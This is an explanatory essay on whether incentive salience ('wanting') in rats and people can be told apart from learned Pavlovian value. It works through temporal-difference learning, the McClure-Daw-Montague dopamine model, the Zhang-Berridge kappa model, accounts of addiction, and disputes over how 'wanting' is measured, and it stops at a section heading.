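# Whether incentive salience can be told apart from learned Pavlovian value

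## What incentive salience claims, and the ideas needed to judge it

Incentive salience is a proposed form of motivation that draws an animal or a person towards a reward, or towards something that has come to predict one. Its proponents also call it 'wanting', in quotation marks, to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace the idea to experiments on rats in the 1980s and a proposal made in 1989. In 1993 they built a theory of drug addiction on it.

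The dispute is over whether incentive salience adds anything to reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how agents learn from reward. That theory already assigns a value to whatever predicts reward. If a cue's pull is that value, 'wanting' is just another name for it. Berridge (2023) grants that desire usually matches predicted gain, so closely that some define desire as the prediction of gain, but argues that the two are distinct and can diverge.

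In a common laboratory procedure, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage a few seconds before the rat gets sugar. The sugar comes whether or not the rat touches the lever. After enough pairings, many rats run to the lever as soon as it appears, then sniff and nibble it. The lever may have acquired a learned value, and the rat may approach whatever has a high value. Or the rat may have learned what the lever predicts, while some further process makes the lever attractive. Running to the lever fits both explanations, so to separate them an experimenter needs a case where the lever's learned value and its attractiveness should differ.

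The lever is a cue, a stimulus that has come to predict something through repeated pairing, and the sugar is its outcome. The learning is Pavlovian, which Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, define as learning in which the cue directly elicits the response, whatever effect the response has on the outcome. In instrumental learning, the animal acts because of what the action has brought or will bring. A rat that nibbles a useless lever is showing a Pavlovian response, and might well keep nibbling even if it got less sugar as a result.

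When a lever signals that food will arrive in a tray, some rats go to the lever (sign-tracking), others go to the tray (goal-tracking), and some switch between the two. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) pooled data from 1,878 rats to classify animals along this range in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*. According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a 2022 review, all three groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food. But two rats can both know this and still store different values for the lever, so the variation alone doesn't show whether sign-trackers have something in addition to learning.

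### 'Wanting', 'liking' and reasoned desire

'Liking', also in quotation marks, is the hedonic impact of an outcome when the animal receives it. Experimenters judge it from facial reactions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats react similarly, so a researcher can infuse a solution into a rat's mouth and score the reaction.

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Rats' facial reactions to taste provided evidence against this. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions central to reward. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they showed normal 'liking' reactions when sugar solution reached their mouths. They could also still learn to dislike a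 taste. Conversely, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reports that electrical stimulation that promoted dopamine release made rats eat intensely without increasing 'liking'. In people, drugs that block dopamine receptors lower ratings of how much more of a food or drug they want, but not of how much they like it.

This is good evidence that 'wanting' differs from pleasure. It is much weaker evidence that 'wanting' differs from learned value, because learned value is not pleasure either. A rat that could no longer use its stored values to guide its movements might also starve beside food it 'liked'.

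'Wanting' also differs from wanting in the ordinary sense, written here without quotation marks. Berridge describes ordinary wanting as a cognitive desire for a goal, typically based on conscious memories and on expectations about what an action will achieve. 'Wanting' tends to come in short peaks when a cue appears, and a person may be unaware of it. The two usually occur together, and 'wanting' makes a desire the person already has more urgent.

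People can also work for something without consciously desiring it. Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. However, an unconscious learned value attached to that button would produce the same presses.

### The Bindra-Toates rule

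For much of the twentieth century psychologists explained motivation through drives. Hunger was an unpleasant state, and animals acted to escape it. Berridge collects results that fit this badly:

- Rats typically do not eat more in a place where they have repeatedly been hungry. If they have also eaten in the presence of a cue while hungry, that cue can later set off eating, even when they are no longer hungry.
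- Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk to go straight into the stomach. They ran to a place where they could drink it.
- Dogs that received their daily calories through a vein went on eating their customary meals as well, and became obese.

In each case, the need or its relief explains less of the behaviour than drive theory predicts, and food the animal can taste, or a cue for such food, explains more.

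The psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of the outcome it predicts. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that bodily state affects the cue much as it affects the outcome. Food is more pleasant to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, an effect physiologists call alliesthesia. On Toates's view, a cue for food also motivates a hungry animal more than a sated one. Under the combined Bindra-Toates rule, how strongly a cue motivates an animal depends on the cue and the animal's current bodily state together, and neither has much motivating power alone.

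Berridge illustrates the rule with a study in which experimenters flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. The faces did not change people's ratings of their own mood, but thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces and less after angry ones. People who were not thirsty showed no such effect. The faces were not learned cues for the drink, so the study is more an analogy for the rule than a test of it, but it does show a stimulus and a bodily state acting together to affect behavior.

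A rat may eat at the sight of a food cue even when it is no longer hungry, so satiety does not always cancel a cue's motivational effect, and the rule should treat bodily state as a matter of degree. More importantly, the rule does not specify what learned information bodily state acts on. This could be a single stored number, a memory of the particular outcome, or several numbers for different kinds of reward. Most of the disagreement in later work is about which of these it is.

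### Learned value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning has an exact account of what a cue acquires. Its central quantity is the value of a situation, which is the total reward the animal can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, write it as

$$V(x) = E\left[r(x) + \gamma\, r(x') + \gamma^2 r(x'') + \cdots\right]$$

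Here $x$ is the present situation (for example, the lever is out), and $x'$ and $x''$ are the next two. The reward in each situation is $r$, and $E$ is an average over chance outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step away is worth compared with the same reward now. Papers in the field usually call $x$ a "state", which can be confused with bodily states such as hunger and thirst.

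The animal does not know $V$ in advance and has to estimate it. In temporal-difference learning it does so by comparing successive expectations. The difference between them is the prediction error:

$$\delta = r(x) + \gamma V(x') - V(x)$$

The first two terms are the reward in the current situation plus the discounted value of the next one. The last term is what the animal expected before. The animal then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one,

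$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\delta$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

In an example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the sugar is worth 1, the lever is worth nothing in itself, and both stored values start at 0. On the first trial, the lever's prediction error is 0 because the sugar that follows has no stored value yet. The sugar's error is $1 - 0 = 1$, so its stored value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the lever's error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, so its stored value rises to 0.225. Over many trials, the sugar's stored value approaches 1 and the lever's approaches 0.9, even though the lever itself never delivers a reward.

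Dopamine neurons at first respond to an unexpected reward and later to the cue that predicts it. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* notes that the prediction error shifts in parallel. One influential view therefore treats dopamine as the signal that updates stored values, while Robinson and Berridge treat it as the source of the cue's pull. An experiment that only links dopamine to reward cues can't show which view is right.

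The lever's value of 0.9 is cached, meaning that it is stored as a single number with no record that it came from sugar. If the trained rat now arrives sated, so that sugar is worth only 0.2 to it, the lever's stored value is still 0.9 when the lever appears. The stored values don't change until the rat tastes the sugar while sated (retasting). The sugar's stored value then drops from 1 to 0.6, and on the next trial the lever's drops from 0.9 to 0.72.

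A model-based value would change sooner. The animal knows that the lever leads to sugar, takes the sugar's present worth of 0.2, and computes $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ the first time it sees the lever. This takes more computation than looking up a number, and it can take far more in a realistic environment with long chains of events. The animal must also know the 0.2. Dayan and Berridge point out that an animal has no memory of what the outcome is worth in a bodily state it has never felt, a problem that experiments on salt appetite make especially clear.

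### How experimenters measure a cue's pull

Meyer and colleagues list three properties that make a cue an incentive: it attracts the animal, the animal desires the cue itself, and it can spur the animal to act. Researchers test the second property by checking whether an animal will work just to make the cue appear. Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from approach, transfer and consumption.

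The lever procedure measures **approach to the cue**. Researchers score each animal by how often, or how soon, it contacts the lever and the food dish, as *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol* explains. Approach is a direct sign of attraction, since touching the lever gains the animal nothing. Experimenters can also show the lever without any outcome, so that a change in behaviour cannot come from tasting the outcome again. The measure requires a cue with a location, because a rat cannot run to a sound that fills the cage.

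**Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer** tests whether a cue raises effort on an action that the animal never learned in that cue's presence. In the typical human version in *The Relationship Between Specific Pavlovian Instrumental Transfer and Instrumental Reward Probability*, participants learn that one image predicts chocolate and another predicts popcorn. Separately, they learn to press a different button for each food. In the final phase, no rewards arrive, and the experimenter occasionally shows an image. Participants then press the button for the food it predicts more than the other button.

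The pressing was never trained together with the image, so a habit of pressing at the sight of it cannot explain the result. But the image may have its effect by reminding people of popcorn. General transfer, in which a cue for one reward raises effort for a different one, avoids this problem, and *General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans* describes it as a motivational effect. However, a cached value with no record of its outcome might also energise actions in general, so general transfer is evidence of motivation but does not show which kind of value produces it.

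**Consumption** is how much the animal eats or drinks when the outcome is freely available. It is evidence about 'wanting' for the outcome itself, and a rise in eating after a cue suggests that the cue contributed. But an animal may also eat more because the food tastes better, so researchers score 'liking' reactions alongside intake. After a change in bodily state, the animal can learn the outcome's new value from the first mouthful. Its intake from then on is weak evidence about whether the cue's motivational pull changed before any new learning.

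### Four accounts of the pull

McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that 'wanting' is the cached value that prediction errors build up. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues argue that the brain computes 'wanting' afresh at each encounter with the cue, by adjusting what it has learned about the reward with a factor for current bodily state, κ (kappa). Dayan and Berridge propose a model-based Pavlovian value, in which the cue evokes the particular outcome it predicts and the brain works out what that outcome is worth now. Millidge and colleagues argue that animals need only store a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and weight each one by present need.

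## The view that 'wanting' is cached value under another name

Sceptics about incentive salience make two charges. The circularity charge is that researchers infer 'wanting' from an animal's pursuit of a reward and then use 'wanting' to explain the pursuit. The relabelling charge is that 'wanting' does explain behaviour, but learning theory already includes it as the cached value of a cue. A critic can't consistently make both charges, because if 'wanting' explains nothing, it can't be another name for cached value, which explains a lot.

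### The circularity charge

On this view, it is circular to say that a rat runs to the lever because it 'wants' the lever, since the running is the only evidence of the 'wanting'.

Long before incentive salience was proposed, psychologists had this argument about Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals repeat acts with satisfying results. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. Leo Postman objected that a critic could reword this as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He thought the rewording was probably unfair but that the danger of circularity was real.

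Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied with a story about a Martian watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. Over many runs, the rat comes to turn right almost every time. Turning right takes it toward a green wall, into a box with knots in the wood, slightly closer to the North Pole, and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter, and that their effect depends heavily on how long ago the rat last ate.

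At this point the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in hungry rats. It then discovers that seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling. Calling seeds a "reinforcer" now makes a testable prediction about how they will affect a response nobody has tried yet. Meehl calls the broader claim, that anything that strengthens one learnable response will strengthen them all, the Weak Law of Effect. Similarly, physicists can define force as whatever accelerates a mass, but Oersted and Ampère still had to discover by experiment that electric currents produce forces.

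Meehl's defence rests mainly on this generality across responses. The feeding schedule also helps, because an experimenter can change it before the test and predict how the behaviour will change. A term that researchers infer from one behaviour can therefore explain others, as long as they state its expected effects in advance.

Robinson and Berridge have themselves accused a rival concept of circularity. In *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (2000), they object to the claim that people take drugs because drugs are positive reinforcers. A positive reinforcer is by definition something that makes the preceding behaviour more likely, so the claim amounts to saying that people take drugs because drugs promote drug-taking. This objection is partly unfair by Meehl's standard, because if cocaine has strengthened lever-pressing in rats, calling it a reinforcer predicts that it will strengthen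 chain-pulling too. But Robinson and Berridge are right that the label doesn't specify which effect of the drug is reinforcing or how this turns into compulsion.

'Wanting' can pass the same test, at least in animals. If a researcher infers from a rat's approach that a lever has a strong pull, the theory predicts that the rat will work just to make the lever appear, and that the lever will make it work harder in other tasks. The researcher can also predict whether hunger or a drug that acts on dopamine should strengthen or weaken these effects. The explanation becomes circular again only if the researcher fits the strength of the pull after seeing the result, which is a real risk with a free parameter such as κ.

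### Critics of human measures

The charge has more force against research on people. Williams and Rhodes (2023) note in *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* that experimenters often measure 'wanting' by how much someone works, or is willing to work, for a reward. They consider such measures indispensable for separating 'wanting' from 'liking'. But they write that in a study that aims to explain behaviour, these measures "confound hedonic motivation with behavior". Asking people how much they want something avoids this problem, but their answers may reflect a reasoned desire.

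Havermans (2011), in *You say it's liking, I say it's wanting*, raises a related problem about food. To show that one task measures 'wanting' and another measures 'liking', a researcher needs a situation in which the two should diverge according to the theory. One is sensitization, a lasting increase in the brain's response after repeated drug use, which should raise 'wanting' but not 'liking'. Havermans found no data suggesting that overeating produces sensitization, and concluded that without it nobody can tell which of the two a task measures. Finlayson and Dalton, in *Current progress in the assessment of 'liking' vs. 'wanting' food*, replied that this was a selective reading that skewed the picture of the field, though they also called the paper timely.

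In *Testing the validity of implicit measures of wanting and liking*, Tibboel, De Houwer and colleagues (2011) ran the kind of check that Meehl's argument requires. They tested 49 smokers twice, once just after smoking and once after twelve hours without nicotine, along with 45 non-smokers. The main tool was the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words with two keys and respond faster when the categories that share a key are ones they associate with each other. One version used the labels "I like" and "I do not like", and the other used "I want" and "I do not want".

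Going without nicotine raised smokers' 'liking' score but left their 'wanting' score unchanged, though the 'wanting' score should have risen most. When asked directly, smokers reported wanting nicotine more after going without, with a smaller difference in liking.

A later experiment, *Heavy social drinkers score higher on implicit wanting and liking* (2015), also produced results unfavorable to the theory. Heavy social drinkers scored higher than both light drinkers and alcohol-dependent patients on both the wanting and liking tests, and the patients scored no differently from the light drinkers. Tibboel and colleagues concluded that their tests were not valid measures of either process. They may well be right, since a test built on the words "I want" could easily pick up a person's goals and opinions. But if researchers discard every measure whose results contradict the theory, no result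 can count against it. They need an independent reason to trust a measure before they use it.

Pool and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, suggest why human results conflict. Most of the studies they reviewed defined wanting and liking much as animal researchers do, but many others measured wanting with methods used elsewhere to measure liking. Pool et al. suspect that many of these measures pick up expected pleasantness, or how good a person thinks the reward will be. Expected pleasantness underlies reasoned desire and differs from both the pleasure of having the reward and the pull of a cue.

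These criticisms make much of the human evidence hard to interpret, but they leave the animal evidence mostly intact. Avoiding circularity doesn't make 'wanting' distinct from learned value, though, because a cached value would also predict approach, effort and sensitivity to dopamine drugs.

### One dopamine signal with two effects

*The debate over dopamine's role in reward* (Berridge, 2006) treats learning and 'wanting' as competing explanations of what dopamine contributes to reward. *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (McClure, Daw and Montague, 2003) had already argued that the two are compatible. On this account, dopamine carries the prediction error, and the same signal both adjusts stored values (learning) and makes the animal more likely to take an action that leads somewhere better than expected (motivation).

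They illustrate this with an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, who trained rats to run down a one-armed maze for sugar solution. Before the test, some rats received an injection that reduced dopamine function, either by inhibiting the region that contains the dopamine neurons or by blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. These rats ran much more slowly than rats given saline. But when the experimenters carried them to the bottle, they drank a normal amount in 30 seconds.

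The model represents the maze as five places: the start, three positions along the arm, and the goal. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and everywhere else brings 0. At each moment the simulated rat considers a step forward or back, works out the prediction error δ that the step would produce, and takes the step with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(\delta - b)}}$$

Here $m$ sets how strongly the error affects the choice, and $b$ represents a drug that blocks dopamine receptors by subtracting a fixed amount from the signal. If the rat rejects the step, time passes and it considers another one, so a rat that rejects many steps runs slowly. After each step, it updates the value of the place it has just left:

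$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha(\delta - b)$$

The drug term appears in both equations, so blocking dopamine affects both the choice of action and the learning.

To illustrate the effect on choice, suppose that $m = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the rat has learned values of 1 for the goal, 0.9 for the last position before it, 0.81 for the middle one and 0.73 for the first. In the middle position, a step forward gives an error of $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$, and the rat takes it with probability 0.5. A step back gives $0.9 \times 0.73 - 0.81 \approx -0.15$, with probability 0.42. These small differences add up to a drift towards the goal. With a strong block, $b = 1$, the probability of taking the forward step drops to 0.12, so the rat hardly moves even though its stored values haven't changed.

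### The older findings that the model covers

Ikemoto and Panksepp observed this immediate slowing. In 1978, Wise and colleagues found a delayed slowing instead. They trained rats to run a similar maze for food, then gave them low doses of pimozide, another drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The rats ran normally on the first day of testing. On the second, a week later, they ran more and more slowly from trial to trial, much like undrugged rats that no longer found food at the goal. A simple motor impairment is an unlikely explanation, since the drug had not slowed them at first.

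McClure and colleagues explain the gradual decline through learning. A trained rat expects the food, so reaching it produces no prediction error, and its dopamine neurons keep firing at their baseline rate. When some receptors are blocked, baseline firing has the same effect as the drop in firing that normally occurs when an expected reward fails to arrive. The stored value of the goal should therefore fall a little on each visit, followed by the values of the places leading to it. A dose too low to disrupt running directly can still lower the values that running depends on. In their simulation, weak blocks gradually slowed the rat in this way.

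The model predicts the gradual decline, which is an advantage over the informal theory of incentive salience because, as McClure and colleagues point out, it was unclear whether that theory did. The model also accounts for the recordings in which dopamine neurons come to respond to the cue instead of the reward. Because the reward received is a separate term in the equations, a drug in the model could weaken pursuit without changing 'liking'.

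The model explains drinking less well. Licking a spout obtains reward, just as running does, so blocking dopamine should suppress both. McClure and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that consuming a reward is automatic or habitual in a way that makes it insensitive to the drug. That assumption may be correct, but it isn't part of the model. They add that the drug's failure to suppress drinking is as much a problem for Berridge and Robinson, who treat consumption as a measure of 'wanting'.

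The experiments also have limits. Ikemoto and Panksepp's drugged rats moved much less even in the start box, before they could run for sugar, so part of the slowing may have been unrelated to the sugar. The rats also had to run the maze to get sugar, whereas a rat that nibbles a lever gets nothing for it. The model shows that stored values can drive useful actions, but to explain why a rat approaches the lever instead of waiting at the food tray, it would need a further assumption about how the value of a situation becomes attached to one object in it.

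### Is 'wanting' the stored value or the prediction error?

Later papers disagree about which quantity in the model is 'wanting', but McClure and colleagues explicitly identify it as the value. They propose that incentive salience "is the expected future reward", refer to the equation that defines value, and repeat the claim in their conclusion. The animal has to estimate this value from experience, so in practice 'wanting' is the cached estimate. The prediction error has a different role, as the dopamine signal the animal uses to learn these values and act on them.

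The confusion comes from two other passages. A figure caption equates the incentive salience hypothesis with the conversion of learned value into a probability of action, which the model carries out through the prediction error. A passage on dopamine-blocking drugs uses "incentive salience" for the dopamine signal of how desirable an action is, which is also the prediction error. Both passages describe how the animal uses 'wanting', and they fit the main definition if we distinguish the quantity from its use.

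Value and prediction error are also nearly equal at the moment that matters most in many experiments. When a lever appears unexpectedly, the prediction error is roughly the lever's value, because the animal was expecting almost nothing. While the lever stays in view, its value remains high, but the error disappears once the animal has registered the lever's arrival. Value therefore more easily explains why a rat keeps nibbling the lever. The short peaks of 'wanting' that Berridge describes look more like the error.

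Edmund Rolls argues for a simpler account on different grounds. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the brain needs only one specification of what counts as a reward, which explains both working to get the reward and the emotion on receiving it. "Incentive salience" then describes conditioned approach. But one specification can still feed two processes, and drugs can affect one without the other, as the rats that ran slowly but drank normally suggest. Rolls's argument is also about 'wanting' and 'liking', so it doesn't show that 'wanting' is a cached value.

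### Addiction as over-prediction

If 'wanting' is predicted reward, addiction could be a prediction that is too high. The philosopher Jeremy Pober (2024) says in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that the reward system of a person with an addiction consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Pober cites Berridge and Robinson's data as support but acknowledges in a note that they interpret the data differently and don't think the brain structures involved compute expected and received reward at all.

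Pober is mainly interested in what a desire is. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had identified desires with what the reward system treats as a reward on receipt. On their view, addiction distorts a prediction but leaves the person's desires unchanged, which can reduce moral responsibility for taking the drug. Pober identifies desires with the prediction instead. If the prediction is inflated, so is the desire, and the argument for reduced responsibility fails as it stands.

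Over-prediction fits many of the findings that Robinson and Berridge use against pleasure-based theories. They point out that drug-taking can rise dramatically as an addiction develops, although people don't report more pleasure from a given dose. In one study they cite, pergolide lowered cocaine users' ratings of feeling "high" and raised their ratings of "I want cocaine", but did not change how much cocaine they took. If pursuit depends on a stored prediction, it need not match the pleasure of the latest dose.

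However, ordinary learning corrects predictions that are too high. If the stored value of a drug is 1 and the drug delivers 0.4, the error is −0.6, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value falls to 0.7 after one dose and 0.55 after two. Years of disappointing doses should therefore cure the addiction. The account can explain why addiction persists only if something keeps the error from turning negative.

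The drug itself could sustain over-prediction by boosting dopamine directly. In McClure and colleagues' learning equation, this would make $b$ negative, the opposite of a blocking drug. With $b = -0.6$, each dose adds 0.6 to the learning signal however well the person predicted it. The stored value stops rising only when it reaches $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$, and further doses hold it there. Over-prediction is then stable but depends on repeated experience of the drug. Robinson and Berridge make the stronger claim that sensitization makes the brain respond more to the cue itself, which can be tested by experiments that raise dopamine without new learning.

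### What the cached account rules out

A cue's cached value, like that of the sated rat's lever, cannot reflect a change in the outcome's worth until the animal experiences the outcome again. The same limit applies if 'wanting' is read as the prediction error, because the animal computes the error at the cue from the same stored values.

The restriction still allows value and behaviour to change in several ways. If the lever appears and nothing follows, its value falls through ordinary extinction. An animal trained both hungry and sated may have learned separate values for "lever while hungry" and "lever while sated", and can switch between them at once. A drug or a bodily state can also change behaviour immediately by acting on $m$ or $b$, making the animal generally more or less ready to act. But none of these would let the animal respond selectively to one cue because that cue's outcome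 has just become more valuable in a bodily state the animal has never experienced.

A hypothetical rat that has never been thirsty has learned that one lever predicts water and another predicts food, and both levers have a stored value of 0.9. The experimenter removes the levers, withholds water for a day, and then presents each lever without delivering water or food. Thirst might make the rat more or less active towards both levers, but their stored values are still equal when they first reappear, so the water lever should gain no advantage over the food lever. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, allow the water lever to become more attractive at once.

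## The view that 'wanting' is computed afresh from learning and bodily state

The water lever can gain an advantage at first sight if its pull isn't a stored value. Berridge, Robinson and colleagues hold that the brain generates this pull afresh each time the lever appears, by combining the learned association between the lever and water with the animal's current thirst.

Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine systems adjust a reward's motivational value rather than produce learning about it. Zhang and colleagues turned this proposal into equations in 2009, partly in reply to McClure and colleagues, whose model they considered a useful first step.

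### The case for a second input

Laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty of it. A rat that runs short for the first time may remember strong salt water only as unpleasant. If a salt cue could become more attractive only after the rat tasted salt again, the cue would keep repelling the rat when it most needed salt. A brain that combines the remembered association with the body's present need can draw the rat toward the cue before it has ever tasted salt while short of sodium.

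Reinforcement-learning theorists had already seen part of the problem. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Peter Dayan and Bernard Balleine noted in 2002 that Pavlovian responses depend directly on whether an animal is hungry, and took this as evidence against a simple system with one set of stored values. One proposed remedy was to let dopamine adjust the vigour of all responses together, but that can't make an animal favour the water lever over the food lever.

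The two-input view can also explain why addiction persists. It does not need to assume that each dose boosts the learning signal. Suppose that a person has correctly learned that a drug is worth 0.4, and that sensitization multiplies the pull of its cues by 3, from 0.4 to 1.2. The drug delivers the 0.4 that the person predicted, so the prediction error is 0 and the learned value does not change. Because sensitization lasts, the person can expect a mediocre experience and still feel drawn to the drug years after the last dose.

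### The claimed separation from memory and prediction

Zhang and colleagues describe a "firewall" between motivation and learning, using four kinds of utility from Daniel Kahneman's work on decisions. Remembered utility is how good a past reward is remembered to be, predicted utility is how good the next one is expected to be, and experienced utility is how good it turns out to be. Decision utility is how strongly the person or animal pursues the reward. On their account, 'wanting' is the decision utility that a cue triggers, and it can rise while the other three stay the same.

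Keeping stored values separate from bodily state is useful because hunger comes and goes several times a day. An animal that rewrote its stored values each time would have to keep relearning them. When the two are separate, hunger can change 'wanting' without altering what the animal has learned.

However, the model assumes that 'wanting' is separate from stable learned values. Zhang and colleagues made κ a separate parameter because they wanted to draw that distinction sharply, so the equations can't also be evidence for it. Experimenters can't observe a stored value directly either. If a cue's pull suddenly increases, the stored value may be intact, or the brain may have quickly revised it. Returning the animal to its original bodily state would be more informative, because if the stored value survived, the old pull should come back at once, without relearning. Experimenters can ask people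 what they expect from a reward, but the answers would miss an unconscious learned value.

### The κ model

The model changes one term in the standard definition of value. In the notation used earlier, where $x$ is the present situation and $x'$ the next, the motivational value of a cue is

$$\tilde V(x) = \tilde r(x, \kappa) + \gamma V(x')$$

The last term is the ordinary stored value of what comes next, discounted by $\gamma$. The first term is the immediate reward after bodily state has adjusted it. Zhang and colleagues offer two ways of making the adjustment. In the multiplicative form,

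$$\tilde r(x, \kappa) = \kappa\, r(x)$$

and in the additive form,

$$\tilde r(x, \kappa) = r(x) + \log \kappa$$

The factor κ is always positive. It is above 1 when the reward's worth increases, as with a new appetite or a sensitized brain, and below 1 when it decreases, as with satiety. At κ = 1 both forms leave the reward unchanged, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so $\tilde V$ equals the ordinary $V$.

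For example, a hungry rat learns that a lever is followed by sugar worth 1, and nothing of value follows the sugar. The rat is later sated, with κ = 0.2. In the multiplicative form, the lever's pull is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ the first time it appears in this state, although the stored value is still 1. If the rat is hungry again the next day, κ and the pull both return to 1.

In this model κ measures how much a need has changed since learning, not how strong it is, so a rat that learned while ravenous and meets the lever again while ravenous has κ = 1. Suppose a rat learns about sugar while sated, and hunger then doubles the sugar's worth, so κ = 2 and the pull doubles. After many hungry trials the stored value will have doubled too. If κ were still 2, the model would count the hunger twice, so κ has to fall back to 1 as learning catches up, but the model has no equation for this.

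Each appetite also has its own κ. Sodium depletion raises κ for salt and its cues, and thirst raises it for water and its cues. With a single κ for all appetites, the model would lose its main advantage, because standard theory already allows for multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same amount to all of them, and neither changes which course of action is best. Zhang and colleagues allow some spillover between appetites, since some people with cocaine addiction also become hypersexual, but they list how the brain directs each κ to the right cue as an unsolved question.

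Because κ adjusts the immediate reward and leaves later rewards alone, the multiplicative form has the same shape as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, economists' model of impatience. Suppose one cue offers a reward of 1 immediately and another offers 2 one step later, with $\gamma = 0.9$. At κ = 1 the later reward is more attractive, at 1.8 against 1. Raising κ to 3 increases the value of the immediate reward to 3 and leaves the later one at 1.8. By raising κ, a strong appetite or a sensitized brain would therefore make an animal choose the immediate reward, even though its estimate of which option is better hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues add that such states might also lower $\gamma$, which would strengthen the effect.

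### Why the model has two forms

The multiplicative form can make a good reward more or less valuable, but it cannot make a negative value positive. Multiplying a negative reward by a positive κ gives a negative result, and a larger κ makes the cue more repellent. Yet salt cues seem to change from repellent to attractive when a rat becomes short of sodium.

Zhang and colleagues reject the obvious fix of letting the multiplier go negative, because it would reverse an animal's ranking of related rewards. Suppose a rat dislikes three salt solutions, the strongest most of all. The table compares a multiplier of −1 with an added constant of 4, which corresponds to a κ of about 55.

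| Salt solution | Stored value | Multiplied by −1 | With 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong | −3 | 3 | 1 |

With the negative multiplier, the solution that the rat disliked most becomes the one it 'wants' most, whereas the added constant makes all three attractive, with the weak one still the most attractive. Zhang and colleagues think the second pattern is closer to real reversals, where the former favourite often remains the least unpleasant option when all of them have become unpleasant.

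Their simulations show how large κ must be to make a repellent salt cue attractive. The cue's stored value falls towards −1.3 during training and has reached about −1.25 by the tenth step, after which a new bodily state begins. In the additive form, κ = 5 adds about 1.61, which raises the cue's value to roughly 0.36 and makes it mildly attractive. With κ = 2, the increase is only 0.69, and the cue still repels. In the multiplicative form, κ = 5 would lower the value to about −6.3, making the cue more repellent.

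The argument from ranking is less convincing for salt than for rewards in general. A body short of sodium gains more from a strong solution than from a weak one, so a reversed ranking might be right. The salt experiment that Zhang and colleagues report used a single concentration, so it can't settle this.

Both forms also have trouble with cues whose learned value is zero. Zhang and colleagues apply the multiplicative form to cases where a cue goes from neutral to 'wanted', but any multiple of 0 is 0, so the cue must have had at least a little value to begin with. The additive form would make even a cue that predicts nothing become attractive, unless the brain withholds the added amount from that cue.

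The larger weakness is that the researcher chooses between the model's forms according to whether the reward changes sign. If the researcher chooses after seeing the result, the model gains a second free parameter on top of κ. Giving salt water several attributes with separate weights could fix this, because a single rule would then apply whether or not the sign changes.

### A chain of two cues

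In the simplest case, one cue comes just before the reward, and the model's predictions differ from those of the cached account only after a change in bodily state. The model's prediction is more distinctive when two cues come in sequence, such as one tone, then another, then sugar. The first tone carries the most information because it comes unexpectedly and predicts both the second tone and the sugar. Zhang and colleagues expect 'wanting' to peak at the second tone, which is closer to the sugar.

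They give the first cue an immediate reward of 0 and the second cue the full reward $r$. Nothing of value follows, so the stored value of the second cue is also $r$. In the multiplicative form this gives

$$\tilde V(\text{first}) = \kappa \times 0 + \gamma r = \gamma r$$

$$\tilde V(\text{second}) = \kappa r + 0 = \kappa r$$

With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the pulls of the first and second cues in the original bodily state are 0.9 and 1. If a drug raises κ to 3, the second cue's pull rises to 3 and the first cue's stays at 0.9. The first cue brings no reward for κ to multiply, and the value it inherits from the second cue is the stored value, which κ does not change.

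This result depends on treating the second cue and the sugar as one moment, as Zhang and colleagues do. If the sugar has its own moment, as in the lever example that introduced prediction errors, neither cue has any immediate reward, so κ changes neither cue's value. But elsewhere in the paper, when they work out what the cached account predicts, they treat the sugar as a separate and more valuable event. In their simulations, κ instead acts on the whole stored value, which in this chain would raise the values of both cues, to 2.7 and 3.

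A defender can reply that κ acts on the reward that a cue brings to mind, much as Bindra proposed, and that the second cue brings it to mind more strongly. This is plausible, but the first cue also predicts sugar. The model therefore needs a rule for how close to the reward a cue must be before κ applies to it, and its prediction about the two cues is only as secure as that rule.

### How 'wanting' is supposed to differ from planning

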